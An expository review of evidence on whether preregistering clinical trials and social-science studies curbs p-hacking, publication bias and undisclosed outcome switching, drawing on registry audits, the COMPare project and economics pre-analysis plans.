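Even comparing trials from the same sponsor can't rule out that a company gives its important trials to a careful team that registers on time and the rest to a careless one. The registry has too little information about individual researchers to check this. Randomly assigning preregistration would be the cleanest test, but Decker and Ottaviani consider it infeasible. A strictly enforced deadline could have let researchers compare trials just before and just after it, but the authorities enforced the law too weakly for that.

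#### The trials that never reported

Only 43.5 per cent of the eligible trials had posted any results, and only 9.5 per cent had posted an exact p-value that Decker and Ottaviani could use. The trials in the sample were larger and better designed than the others, so Decker and Ottaviani expect worse problems among those they could not examine, which seems likely. But nobody knows how the missing trials would change the comparison. If sponsors did not report their preregistered failures, preregistration would look more effective than it is. A density test would not detect this if non-reporting increased gradually as results got weaker, with no sharp break at 1.96.

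Two earlier findings by the same team suggest further caution. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, found that, across the whole registry, only phase 3 trials run by smaller companies showed a statistically significant jump in results at the significance threshold. They also found that 46 per cent of industry's phase 2 results were significant, compared with 71 per cent in phase 3. More than half of that increase came from companies dropping drugs that had done badly in phase 2, and for the ten largest companies these decisions explained almost all of the increase.

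So a success rate depends heavily on which treatments researchers choose to test, whatever they do with their data afterwards. The same may be true of the heart trials. At least eight of the 25 later trials tested hormones, vitamins or fatty acids, and none of those eight found a benefit.

### Who paid for the trial

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided that problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. It covered 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, for instance, made the antidepressant Effexor and was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those 14 trials, and in one of three trials with other funding.

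Across the whole sample, a drug looked 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial, which is about half the average advantage of a drug over the comparison arm (0.35). Doses, trial length and patients' characteristics explained very little of this effect. Publication explained more, because manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if the company's drug had done well. The result made little difference to publication for arms without a manufacturer's backing.

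If sponsors bury unfavourable trials, a registry should make that harder. Oostrom tested this in two ways:

- In trials published up to 2005, the sponsorship effect was 0.221 standard deviations. In later trials it was smaller by 0.155, which leaves about 0.07. This drop is statistically significant.
- In unregistered trials the effect was 0.190. In registered trials it was smaller by the same amount, 0.190, which leaves nothing. This difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a 95 per cent interval around it runs from a reduction of about 0.39 to a slight increase.

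Since the drugs are the same, a shift towards less promising treatments can't explain the decline, though it might for the heart trials. Other changes over time still could. Registered trials came about ten years later than unregistered ones on average, after journals had begun demanding more openness generally and Congress had passed the reporting law. The effect kept shrinking after 2007, and Oostrom says it is difficult to separate registration from these other changes. The first comparison also sorts trials by publication date. The median gap between registration and publication was four years, so many trials in the later group must have started before the journals' rule applied.

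The comparison by registration is also limited because only 12 per cent of the sample had registered. Oostrom treats a trial as preregistered if it has a number on ClinicalTrials.gov, but sponsors can get a number after the trial has started or even finished. So this comparison covers registration at any time, not only before a trial began.

Her data also raise a doubt about how registration could have worked. Her sample has results for 23 per cent of the 163 antidepressant trials that entered the registry between 2006 and 2010. If hidden trials cause the sponsorship effect, registration can hardly have removed it by getting results published, because most results were still missing. Companies may have become warier of hiding a trial that outsiders could now count, but that would change which trials they publish, and the group of registered trials in her sample is too small to show such a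 change. Repeating the analysis with more recent trials, most of which are registered, would help.

### Studies that found no change

A 2015 paper by Albert Fang, Grant Gordon and Macartan Humphreys found no evidence that medical journals' 2005 registration rule had affected publication bias, as Decker and Ottaviani report. The team had the data but registered its analysis before looking at it, according to a message from Humphreys that the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) posted on his blog. The researchers planned to compare, among other things, the share of p-values just below 0.05 before and after the rule.

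The analysis was fixed in advance, so the team could not have picked a method to get a null result. But commenters on Gelman's blog pointed out weaknesses in the design before the results came in. The team knew only the year of publication and had no comparison group of journals without the rule, so it could not separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that changed around 2005. Editors who preferred significant results could also keep choosing them from among the preregistered trials, which would leave the published p-values looking the same even if researchers had stopped p-hacking.

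Patchy enforcement may matter more than any of these. Abrams and colleagues cite a check of 323 trials published in leading medical journals in 2008, three years after the rule took effect. Researchers had never registered 89 of the trials, and had registered 48 only after the trial ended. Another 39 were registered in time but without a clear description of the primary outcome. Only 147 trials, or 46 per cent, were properly registered in advance. If the rule reached fewer than half of the papers, it would have to change those papers a great deal to shift the average.

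Rasmussen, Lee and Bero compared registered and unregistered published trials of new cancer drugs. *Effect of oncology trial registration on published findings* (2010), a digest of their paper by the European Association of Science Editors, says that registration alone may not be enough to reduce bias. Most registered cancer trials remained unpublished, so journal readers would still see a selected group.

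Abrams and colleagues are the most sceptical. They call the success of ClinicalTrials.gov "largely a myth" and warn economists against taking it as a model. Their own field, economics, has done worse, with more than 90 per cent of its randomised trials unregistered and only about half of the registered ones entered before the experiment began. In a 2023 version of their paper, which Decker and Ottaviani cite, they found that preregistration in the economics registry had no effect on signs of p-hacking. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues likewise found no meaningful difference in economics journals, except where researchers had filed a complete analysis plan. But economists have no legal duty to register and could do so as late as the day they submitted a paper, so we can infer little from these results about a drug company whose approval depends on one outcome.

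The medical part of their work is an audit of 300 trials preregistered on ClinicalTrials.gov between March 2000 and July 2005. Research assistants scored how precisely each entry described its primary outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 5. A bare word like "health" scored 0, "Number of fruits consumed at school per week" scored 3, and an outcome that also named the fruit and the school term scored 5. The median outcome scored about 3, which leaves a researcher some room to decide later what to count and when. By the time of the audit, a primary outcome had changed in 51 per cent of the entries.

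The assistants then found papers from 278 of the trials. On average, a paper reported 0.4 primary outcomes that the entry did not list and omitted 0.4 that the entry did list. Some of these departures may have had good reasons, such as a new measurement that became possible halfway through. The original entries may also have been vaguer than the scores suggest, because a database reset in June 2005 erased many of the first versions and the assistants had to use later ones.

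The audit does not contradict Decker and Ottaviani, because it covers the registry's first five years, before the journals' rule took full effect, and the registry grew mostly after 2007. But it shows how a trial can count as preregistered in all of these studies even though its researchers committed to very little, since the studies check whether an entry existed and sometimes its date.

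## Once a plan is on record, do researchers keep to it?

Many researchers depart from their registered plans, and they seldom say so. The departures that Abrams and colleagues found in early registered trials are common across many branches of medicine. Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the one registered, without disclosing the change. Someone who reads only the paper can't detect it, because the new outcome appears in place of the planned one.

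### One trial, step by step

REEACT was a British trial of two computer programmes that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, to people with depression. Patients received usual care from their family doctor, either alone or with one of the programmes. The team registered the trial in August 2007, well before enrolling anyone. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *The Randomised Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Acceptability of Computerised Therapy (REEACT)* (2007), lists the primary outcome as depression at four months, measured by the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, and an "International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) depression score".

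The BMJ, a British medical journal, published the results in November 2015. The paper's primary outcome was the PHQ-9 alone, converted into a yes-or-no measure of whether the patient was depressed. The paper omitted the ICD-10 score, and the authors did not mention that they had registered it.

Researchers from COMPare, a University of Oxford project, spotted this. They looked for the earliest document that fixed the outcomes, checked that it predated the trial, and listed every outcome in it. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each one and noted any outcome that was not on the list. They also reported that a registered quality-of-life measure was missing from the BMJ's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (2015) and that the paper had three new secondary outcomes. They wrote to the journal in December, and the argument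 that followed is on the paper's response page.

REEACT's investigators answered that the paper matched their protocol, the full plan of the trial, and that the registry entry linked to that protocol. COMPare found that the linked protocol dated from December 2012, three years after data collection began. The investigators also said that they would publish the quality-of-life results in a separate economic paper, and that their full report to the funder, which came out a few weeks after the BMJ paper, had a chapter on changes to the plan. They eventually accepted that their reporting of the change "could have been better".

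According to the journal's formal correction, also titled *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (2016), the original protocol had paired the PHQ-9 with a computer-run diagnostic interview, which the team dropped before the trial started. The registry, the original protocol and the paper therefore each gave a different primary outcome for REEACT. The team amended other parts of the registry entry in October 2008 but not the outcome, which still has its 2007 wording. Merino and Loder (2016), two of the journal's editors, wrote that the BMJ should have noticed the discrepancies during review.

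The change was probably harmless. The team made it before there were any results, and neither programme helped patients, so it did not make the treatment look better. But a reader in November 2015 could not have told whether the researchers had dropped a disappointing result.

One such case is Study 329, GlaxoSmithKline's trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. Mahtani (2016), in *How often are outcomes switched in clinical trials?*, recounts that the protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, none of which favoured the drug. The investigators measured 19 more, and four of the 27 favoured paroxetine. The 2001 paper presented those four as if they had been the main outcomes. By the same arithmetic as for ten outcomes, a useless drug tested on 27 independent outcomes has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one significant result in its favour. Doctors wrote two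 million prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, and a later reanalysis found an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour among those who took the drug.

### How often papers depart from the registry

In *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) collected 27 studies that had compared registry entries with papers. In the median study, the registered and published primary outcomes differed in 31 per cent of trials. Across the middle half of the studies, the figure ranged from 17 to 45 per cent.

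Some of this spread comes from which version of the registry entry each study used, because sponsors can edit an entry at any time. Eighteen studies used the entry as it stood on the day they searched, and their median was 26 per cent. Six used the outcome registered before the trial enrolled patients, and their median was 41 per cent, with none below 30. Jones and colleagues infer that researchers often edit the registered outcome afterwards to match the paper. The 41 per cent figure is more useful because an outcome entered after the trial couldn't have bound the researchers.

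The most common discrepancy was a published primary outcome that was not in the registry, which occurred in 13 per cent of the trials for which the studies gave details. In 9 per cent, the registered outcome was missing from the published paper, and in 8 per cent the researchers had measured it at a different time. In other trials, researchers had made the registered primary outcome secondary or made a secondary outcome primary. These counts include a few changes that authors explained, so they are broader than outcome switching in the strict sense.

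Eight studies examined whether the changes helped the trial look successful. In the median study, half of the changes favoured a statistically significant result. The true share could be higher, because in up to half of the trials researchers could not tell whether the changes favoured significance, for instance where the paper left out the result for the registered outcome. Measuring the bias would also require knowing how many changes made results look weaker. A literature review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, cites a 2024 study of stroke trials, which found that trials with negative findings tended to leave out registered outcomes, while those with positive findings tended to add new ones.

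Vague entries make all these figures less certain. Among the studies that recorded this problem, a median of 15 per cent of entries had an undefined or unclear primary outcome. The problem looks much worse under stricter standards. For *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026), Ying, Ninan and colleagues had people assess 538 primary and secondary outcomes as first registered for 75 trials. Only 13 per cent were completely defined, and only 22 per cent specified whether researchers would treat the values as a scale or as categories. REEACT's entry did not specify this either, which let the team turn a severity score into a yes-or-no result. Its other registered measure, an "International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) depression score", was also unclear. When COMPare searched Google for that phrase, the only hit was REEACT's own entry. When an entry is this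 vague, an auditor may wrongly accuse a team of switching outcomes or miss a switch that did happen.

Nearly all the studies in Jones and colleagues' review included trials that began before the journals' 2005 rule, but much more recent trials of COVID-19 treatments suggest that things have not improved. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared registered and reported primary outcomes in 212 trials and found differences in 104 (49 per cent). Sixteen of the 104 trial reports included a reason for the difference. The research teams were working in a hurry on a poorly understood disease, so many of them probably had good reasons that they didn't write down.

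Outcomes also change in cohort studies, in which researchers follow people who did and did not receive a treatment, without deciding who gets it. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the BMJ, examined 124 such studies registered within a month of the start date between 2014 and 2016. In 60 of them (48 per cent) the primary outcome had changed, and two of those 60 papers included an explanation. Among 57 studies for which the direction could be assessed, 44 (77 per cent) had changed in a way that favoured statistical significance, for example by adding a significant primary outcome or demoting a non-significant one. Some of this could be unintentional, because if most of a study's outcomes are significant, a new one picked at random usually will be too. But 77 per cent is high, and researchers who register a cohort study are probably more conscientious than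 most, since the journals' rule covers only trials.

Only 30 of the 124 entries fully specified the primary outcome. In an earlier conference abstract on the same project, *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, Song, Jespersen and colleagues report that researchers most often left out how they would summarise results within each group. A researcher who has not chosen in advance between an average and a percentage above some cut-off can try both.

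### Changes inside the registry entry

ClinicalTrials.gov and the German trial registry keep a dated copy of every version of an entry. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) used software to retrieve the full histories of 1,746 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. Two reviewers then compared each trial's primary outcomes at successive stages. They called a change major if the researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one, and minor if only a detail had changed, such as measuring at 48 hours instead of 24.

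| Stage of the trial | Trials with any change | Trials with a major change |
|---|---|---|
| Between start and completion | 167 | 66 |
| Between completion and publication | 159 | 49 |
| After publication | 131 | 36 |
| At any of these stages | 393 (23%) | 142 (8%) |

The rows add up to more than the total because some researchers changed their entry more than once. Changes made while a trial is running can be sensible responses to practical problems. Changes made after completion are harder to justify, because the researchers have finished collecting data for the primary outcome and can no longer change how they run the trial, though some may only be late record-keeping. Holst and colleagues did not know when each team finalised its dataset, so they can't say how many teams had seen results before changing their entry.

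The reviewers also read the papers for a random sample of 292 trials. In 120 (41 per cent), the published primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41, the paper matched the latest entry only because the researchers had changed the entry after the trial began. Comparing the papers with only the latest entries would have missed the changes in these 41 trials, a quarter of the 161 in which the outcome changed. Thirteen of the changes it would have missed were major. Only two of the 161 papers reported that the outcome had changed.

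*Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* found 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registry versions of 122 drug trials, but only 9 between the last version and the paper. This suggests that comparing papers with the last registry version, without checking version histories, can miss most of these changes.

An edited entry is not evidence of misconduct, however. In Holst and colleagues' data, industry sponsors had changed the entry in 47 per cent of their trials and other sponsors in 14 per cent, which may only mean that companies keep their entries up to date. A count of edits would also have missed REEACT's change of outcome, because its team never updated that part of the entry. Changes were less common in trials registered later, but this is weak evidence of better behaviour, because every trial in the sample had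 to finish by 2017, so the later ones were mostly shorter and had less time to change.

These counts also depend on uncertain judgments about whether an outcome changed. Before discussion, the reviewers comparing registry entries with papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 48 of the 292 papers, the authors named no primary outcome, so the reviewers had to infer it.

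### What happened when someone told the journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials published by five leading medical journals between 19 October and 30 November 2015, to find out whether the journals would correct misreported outcomes once someone pointed them out. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. Under these guidelines, authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any change made after the trial started. The team therefore counted openly declared changes as correct reporting.

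Authors correctly reported 76 per cent of 97 planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without identifying them as new. The team found at least one discrepancy in 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) and wrote to the journal about each of those trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
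|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 (all online, two also in print) |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 (in print, after 150 days on average) |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The trials' main conclusions are less at risk than the 87 per cent figure suggests. Authors misreported only 23 primary outcomes, so at least 35 of the 58 letters concerned only secondary or added outcomes. The New England Journal published none of the letters but had the best record on primary outcomes.

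Its editors told COMPare that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any reader could compare a paper with the registry and the protocol. They also said they lacked space for every secondary outcome, although papers in the journal had added an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes per trial. JAMA's editors considered errors in registry entries the responsibility of the people who run the registries. The Lancet published most of COMPare's letters, usually with the investigators' replies, but its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes had been misreported.

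Annals editors disputed COMPare's methods at length and advised readers not to treat its assessments as accurate. After that notice appeared, no investigators whose trials were published in Annals gave a substantive response. The editors said they relied on protocols because registry entries were often outdated or vague, but none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. One paper said its protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. Annals corrected the paper's statement, and in April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication. It told journalists that it had planned the change before COMPare raised its concerns.

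The investigators were more willing to engage. A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, analyses the 20 replies to the 23 published letters. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, most of them with caveats. Three others said they should have updated their registry entry. That would have made the change harder to spot, because the entry would then have matched the paper and only the version history would have shown the difference.

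### Legitimate changes

Editors and investigators had a serious defence. Plans can be wrong, and an investigator who learns halfway through a trial that a measurement doesn't work ought to change it. The Annals editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Holst and colleagues agree that changes may be well justified and sometimes desirable. But CONSORT already allows changes, as long as authors report and explain them. COMPare needed only two sentences to disclose that it had added two outcomes to its own study after seeing how the project had gone.

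Other researchers argued that they had settled the outcomes in the protocol, and that the registry entry was only a summary. This is a good answer if outsiders can read a protocol that predates the trial. COMPare used such protocols instead of registry entries whenever it could find them, but they were available for only 29 of the 67 trials. When the protocol is secret or written later, the registry entry is the only dated evidence of the plan. A team with several conflicting documents can also point to whichever one matches its paper.

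The PATHWAY-2 investigators, who were testing blood pressure drugs, said that they had fixed their outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which drug. This is the strongest version of the defence, because someone who doesn't know who took the drug can't choose the outcome that makes it look best. CONSORT's rule covers any change after the trial starts, which is stricter than necessary to prevent this kind of bias. But readers have to be able to confirm that the outcomes were fixed before unblinding. COMPare found one set of outcomes for PATHWAY-2 on ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2015, another in July, and a third in the June protocol.

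Investigators also objected that COMPare counted the same measure at different times as separate outcomes. Under this rule, REEACT's four secondary measures became 11 outcomes, so one missing questionnaire counted as three unreported outcomes. The rule inflates the totals, but its purpose is to detect selective reporting. A treatment can appear to work at three months and not at twelve, so a team that can choose which date to report can choose the more favorable result.

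A legitimate reason for departing from the plan is, on balance, a good defence against a charge of cheating, which COMPare was careful not to make. It doesn't excuse the failure to disclose the change, since an author could easily have included the reason in the paper.

### Who checks, and who acts

COMPare needed between one and seven hours to check a trial, and at least three people reviewed each one. REEACT's investigators estimated that their trial had taken more than 100,000 person-hours. Seven hours is less than 0.01 per cent of that, so a journal could reasonably check every trial it publishes, and its editors could ask the researchers about anything unclear. Checking is much harder for outside volunteers, who have to be sure of every discrepancy before they accuse anyone. If journals leave checking to readers, as the New England Journal suggested, each reader has to repeat the work.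 COMPare had planned to keep monitoring trials but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters.

Few people routinely checked papers against registered plans. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that peer reviewers do not routinely consult registries. Holst and colleagues add that version histories are hard to find and slow to read.

Software could now do much of the comparison. Ying and colleagues used OpenAI language models to compare the outcomes first registered for 150 trials with those in the latest ClinicalTrials.gov record, which includes posted results. The method detected 97 per cent of changed outcome definitions, and 95 per cent of the changes it flagged were real. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. At the higher price, checking all 4,574 trials that met the study's criteria would cost about $8,200. The method does not check journal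 papers, so it would miss a sponsor who posts the registered outcome there but publishes a different one in a journal. Someone would also still have to ask the investigators whether a change was justified.

Easier detection would not have made much difference to how journals treated COMPare either. The project gave editors finished comparisons for 58 trials, free of charge and with the underlying data online, but only REEACT's paper received a formal correction to its outcomes.

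## Does a more detailed plan bind more tightly?

Some clinical researchers could change an outcome without contradicting the registry because they had registered so little. Trial registries collect a study's design and outcomes but do not require a plan for the statistical analysis. Psychologists and economists took up preregistration later, mostly by choice, and their filings range from a few sentences to a pre-analysis plan, a detailed advance statement of which tests they will run, on which data, and how they will report them. This range lets auditors compare brief plans with detailed ones.

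### A vague plan and a specific one

Psychologists might test whether keeping a diary of good events for a week raises self-esteem. They could measure it with the Rosenberg scale, a questionnaire of ten statements that people rate from 1 to 4. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, use this scale to show that a plan can look precise and still leave researchers many choices. Researchers who name only the scale can later drop some of the statements, or combine the ratings in whichever way gives the best result. The table shows two invented plans for the diary experiment.

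| Decision | Vague plan | Specific plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The diary will affect self-esteem | The diary group will have a higher average score than the control group on day 8 |
| Measure | Rosenberg scale | Sum of all ten ratings, with the negative statements reversed |
| Sample size | At least 100 people | Exactly 200 people, 100 in each group, and no analysis until the last one finishes |
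| Missing answers | No rule | Drop anyone who skips two or more statements; fill a single gap with that person's average |
| Outliers | Remove extreme scores | Remove scores more than 3 standard deviations from the group's average, and also report the result with them included |
| Test | Compare the two groups | Two-sided t-test, threshold 0.05, no adjustment for other variables |
| Unplanned analyses | No rule | Report them under a separate heading as exploratory |

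Suppose the researchers with the vague plan have two defensible options on each of five points: which statements to count, how to treat missing answers, which scores are extreme, whether to adjust for age, and whether to stop at 100 people or go on. Their plan then allows 2⁵ = 32 analyses, compared with one under the specific plan. If the diary did nothing and the 32 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 81 per cent. The real figure would be much lower, because the analyses share most of their data, but it would still be above the 5 per cent that the researchers would claim.

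### What researchers file when they can choose

Most real plans are closer to the vague version. Bakker and colleagues compared plans on two forms from OSF, a public registry run by the Center for Open Science. One form has 26 questions with detailed instructions, and the other gives very little guidance. The team scored each plan on 29 decisions that researchers could exploit. A 0 meant that the plan did not restrict the choice, and a 3 meant that it settled the choice completely and explicitly ruled out anything else. The median plan averaged 0.81 on the structured form and 0.57 on the open one. No plan averaged more than 1.47.

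The scoring was strict, since many researchers would see no need to state that they won't do anything else. But a score of 2 required only a rule that another person could reproduce, and most plans fell well short of that too. The researchers gave no rule for outliers in 85 per cent of plans on the open form and 58 per cent on the structured one.

People mostly answered the questions on the form. The structured form has a question about the criteria for drawing conclusions, such as the significance threshold, and only 2 per cent of its users left these out, compared with 85 per cent of those using the open form. Neither form has a question about what to do if the data don't fit the assumptions of the statistical test, and 85 per cent of the structured plans didn't cover this.

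The structured form may have less effect than these figures suggest, because researchers chose which form to use. Someone who wants to keep their options open would probably avoid its 26 questions. Users of the structured form could also win $1,000 for publishing the study, and staff at the Center for Open Science checked that they had answered every question.

The plans were also hard to read. Two coders independently counted the hypotheses in each one and agreed only 14 per cent of the time. An auditor who can't tell how many predictions a plan contains can't check whether the paper reports them all.

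In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) assessed 300 psychology studies on whether someone else could carry out the study from the plan alone and whether the published paper matched the plan. More comprehensive templates typically went with more usable plans, as in Bakker's sample, but plans often lacked methodological details. Bielefeld University reports a similar gap in a 2025 study of psychologists at German-speaking institutions, in which Lena Hahn and colleagues found that almost half of the preregistrations lacked at least one of the procedural details they were looking for.

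### Whether the papers matched the plans

*Psychological Science*, a leading journal, puts a badge on papers whose authors have publicly preregistered a study. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every paper that earned this badge between February 2015 and November 2017, 23 papers with 38 plans. They had to set aside 11 plans, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing. Most of those seven didn't describe the statistical analysis at all. The journal had not reviewed the plans before awarding the badge.

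That left 27 studies, presumably the better documented ones. Claesen and colleagues compared each plan with its paper on six points: hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding participants, procedure and analysis. Researchers followed the plan completely in two studies and disclosed every change in one more. In the remaining 24 (89 per cent), they left at least one change undisclosed or only partly disclosed. They changed the analysis in 18 studies and did not fully disclose the change in 13 of them. They changed the exclusion rules in 17 and did not fully disclose the change in 12.

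Those decisions matter most for p-hacking, since a researcher can make them after seeing the data. The audit of 300 studies found inconsistencies in the same places, mainly data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. Van den Akker's team adds in a conference poster, *Preregistration in Psychology*, that authors rarely discussed their deviations.

Smaller audits had similar results. Poole, Linden and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, could assess only 14 of 31 sampled papers, mostly because the other plans lacked detail. In 28 per cent of the 14, the researchers either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Heirene, LaPlante and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, found undeclared deviations in 13 of 20 papers on gambling, with an average of 2.25 per paper. They also found that between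 2017 and 2020 plans became more specific and papers followed them more closely. The larger audit found no such improvement, so the field as a whole may not be improving as quickly as gambling research did.

These audits can't show whether people keep to specific plans more than to vague ones. When a plan was too vague to tell, Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation. They also report that Heirene's team, in an earlier version of its paper, could not decide on 40.6 per cent of its scores. In the diary experiment, a paper that dropped three of the ten statements would count as deviating from the specific plan but complying with the vague one. A more detailed plan therefore gives an auditor more chances to find a deviation, and a rule that rewarded researchers for following their plans would also reward them for writing vaguer ones.

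### When researchers should depart from a plan

As in clinical trials, deviating from the plan is often the right decision. Claesen and colleagues cite the slogan that preregistration is "a plan, not a prison". The data may violate an assumption behind the planned test, or so many participants may drop out of a field experiment that the original design no longer works. Reviewers sometimes ask for a different analysis, and some plans contain mistakes.

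Here too, the condition is that researchers tell the reader what they changed. The disclosure can be very short. One team in the *Psychological Science* sample had planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Another had planned to exclude people who failed a check question. After seeing the data, it also excluded four who had clearly not followed the instructions. The team listed the planned and unplanned exclusions separately and reported that putting the four back changed none of the results. A reader can then judge the decision without trusting the team's motives.

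The audits suggest that most people don't make this effort. Claesen and colleagues asked the papers' 23 corresponding authors for comments, and 19 replied. Some had not mentioned a step, such as removing duplicate internet addresses from an online survey, because they considered it standard practice. Others thought a difference of a few participants too small to mention. These explanations are reasonable, and the researchers corrected 14 of Claesen's 162 assessments. But they also show that there was no agreement on which deviations were worth reporting. To get the badge, authors had to fill in a form for disclosing changes "if any", which left that judgement to them.

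In a student thesis, *False-Positive Social Psychology*, Cheng found deviations in 19 of 32 preregistered papers from a major psychology journal, then simulated how typical deviations affect the rate of false positives. Deviations that added more tests or more varied ones raised the rate most, and the worst case tripled it, which would turn 5 per cent into 15. So when a paper doesn't disclose its changes, readers can't know whether its significance threshold still limits false positives to the stated rate, though many changes would hardly matter.

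Cheng also noticed that the time needed to audit a plan depended on its length and format, and recommended the eight-question template from the registry AsPredicted. This advice is in tension with Bakker's finding that more prompts produce tighter plans. A long plan leaves the researcher less freedom but takes longer to check, and a plan may not constrain the researcher if no reviewer reads it.

### Positive results in preregistered psychology

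Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 non-preregistered ones on similar topics from the same years to test whether preregistered studies report fewer positive results. On average, 69 per cent of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68 per cent in the others. Effect sizes were smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29, against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant.

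The comparison could have missed a real effect. Converted into percentages, the study's 99 per cent interval runs from roughly 55 to 79 per cent positive for the preregistered studies, so a drop of ten points would fit the data. The team also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, it counted the first result that matched each registered hypothesis. Other papers had no registered hypotheses, so it counted every result except checks and those the authors had called exploratory. Minor results are probably significant less often than main ones, which would lower the figure for ordinary studies and hide some of the benefit of preregistration.

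Van den Akker and colleagues cite earlier research that did find a gap, including a comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz in which 64 per cent of results were positive in preregistered papers and 79 per cent in others. But that sample included Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, 81 per cent of preregistered studies and 97 per cent of the rest reported at least one significant association. Only 26 of the 515 studies were preregistered, so a few different results would noticeably change the 81 per cent figure.

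The clearer differences in the 193 pairs concern what researchers did before collecting data. They ran a power analysis, which calculates how many participants are needed to detect the effect, in 55 per cent of the preregistered studies and 23 per cent of the others. The median sample was 216 participants in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Preregistration forms often prompt for a power analysis, so writing the plan may have made people think about sample size while they could still change it. It's also possible that careful researchers both preregister and recruit more people. The paper cites a separate study by Bakker's group in which templates that recommended a power analysis did not lead to larger samples, which favours the second explanation.

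Larger samples could have concealed a fall in p-hacking, since bigger studies detect more real effects. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size, and the gap stayed close to zero. They also departed from their own plan, which was to count predictions of no effect, because they later realised that including these made the comparison unfair. They explain the change and report both results, which are nearly identical.

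### Economics trials with a full plan

The best evidence on how much detail matters comes from economics. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. They saw signs of less p-hacking, and of less publication bias (the tendency to publish significant results more readily than others), only in trials with a full plan.

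For a 2022 working paper, Brodeur and colleagues collected the main results from 314 articles published between 2018 and 2021. They counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers had registered it before it ended, and as having a full plan if they had also attached a written analysis plan by then. They then ran caliper tests like those Decker and Ottaviani used on drug trials, with a main window of 0.5 on either side of the significance threshold.

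The share of statistically significant results was 1.8 percentage points lower in preregistered trials than in the others, but with a standard error of 2.7 points, this is indistinguishable from no difference. Among preregistered trials, the share was 6.3 points lower in those with a plan than in those without, which could still be chance. After adjustments for the year, the journal and the authors' characteristics, this gap grew to between 11 and 14 points, depending on the adjustments and the width of the window, and became statistically significant.

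A separate method estimates how many times more likely journals were to publish a significant result than a non-significant one. A value of 1 would mean no preference.

| Randomised trials in economics | Likelihood of publication, significant relative to non-significant results |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| All preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, no analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered, with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

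The difference between the last two rows could come from which economists write detailed plans, rather than from the plans themselves. If plans reduced the bias and registration alone did nothing, preregistered trials without a plan should look like unregistered ones, at about 1.67, and preregistered trials as a whole should do better than that. Instead, those without a plan look worse than unregistered trials, and the overall figure is almost the same. It is hard to see how registering a trial could make researchers more selective. Sorting would produce this pattern if careful economists attach plans and less careful ones just register, even if the plans don't change what either group does.

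Sorting may not be the full explanation. More than half of the preregistered results came from the five most prestigious journals, compared with a fifth of the other results, and those journals may favour striking findings more. Trials that economists preregister might therefore start with more bias, which a plan might reduce. The caliper tests still find the gap when they compare trials within the same journal, so differences between journals probably don't explain all of it. The estimates in the table are less certain for the smaller groups. Brodeur and colleagues accept that researchers choose whether to preregister, and nobody has assigned plans at random.

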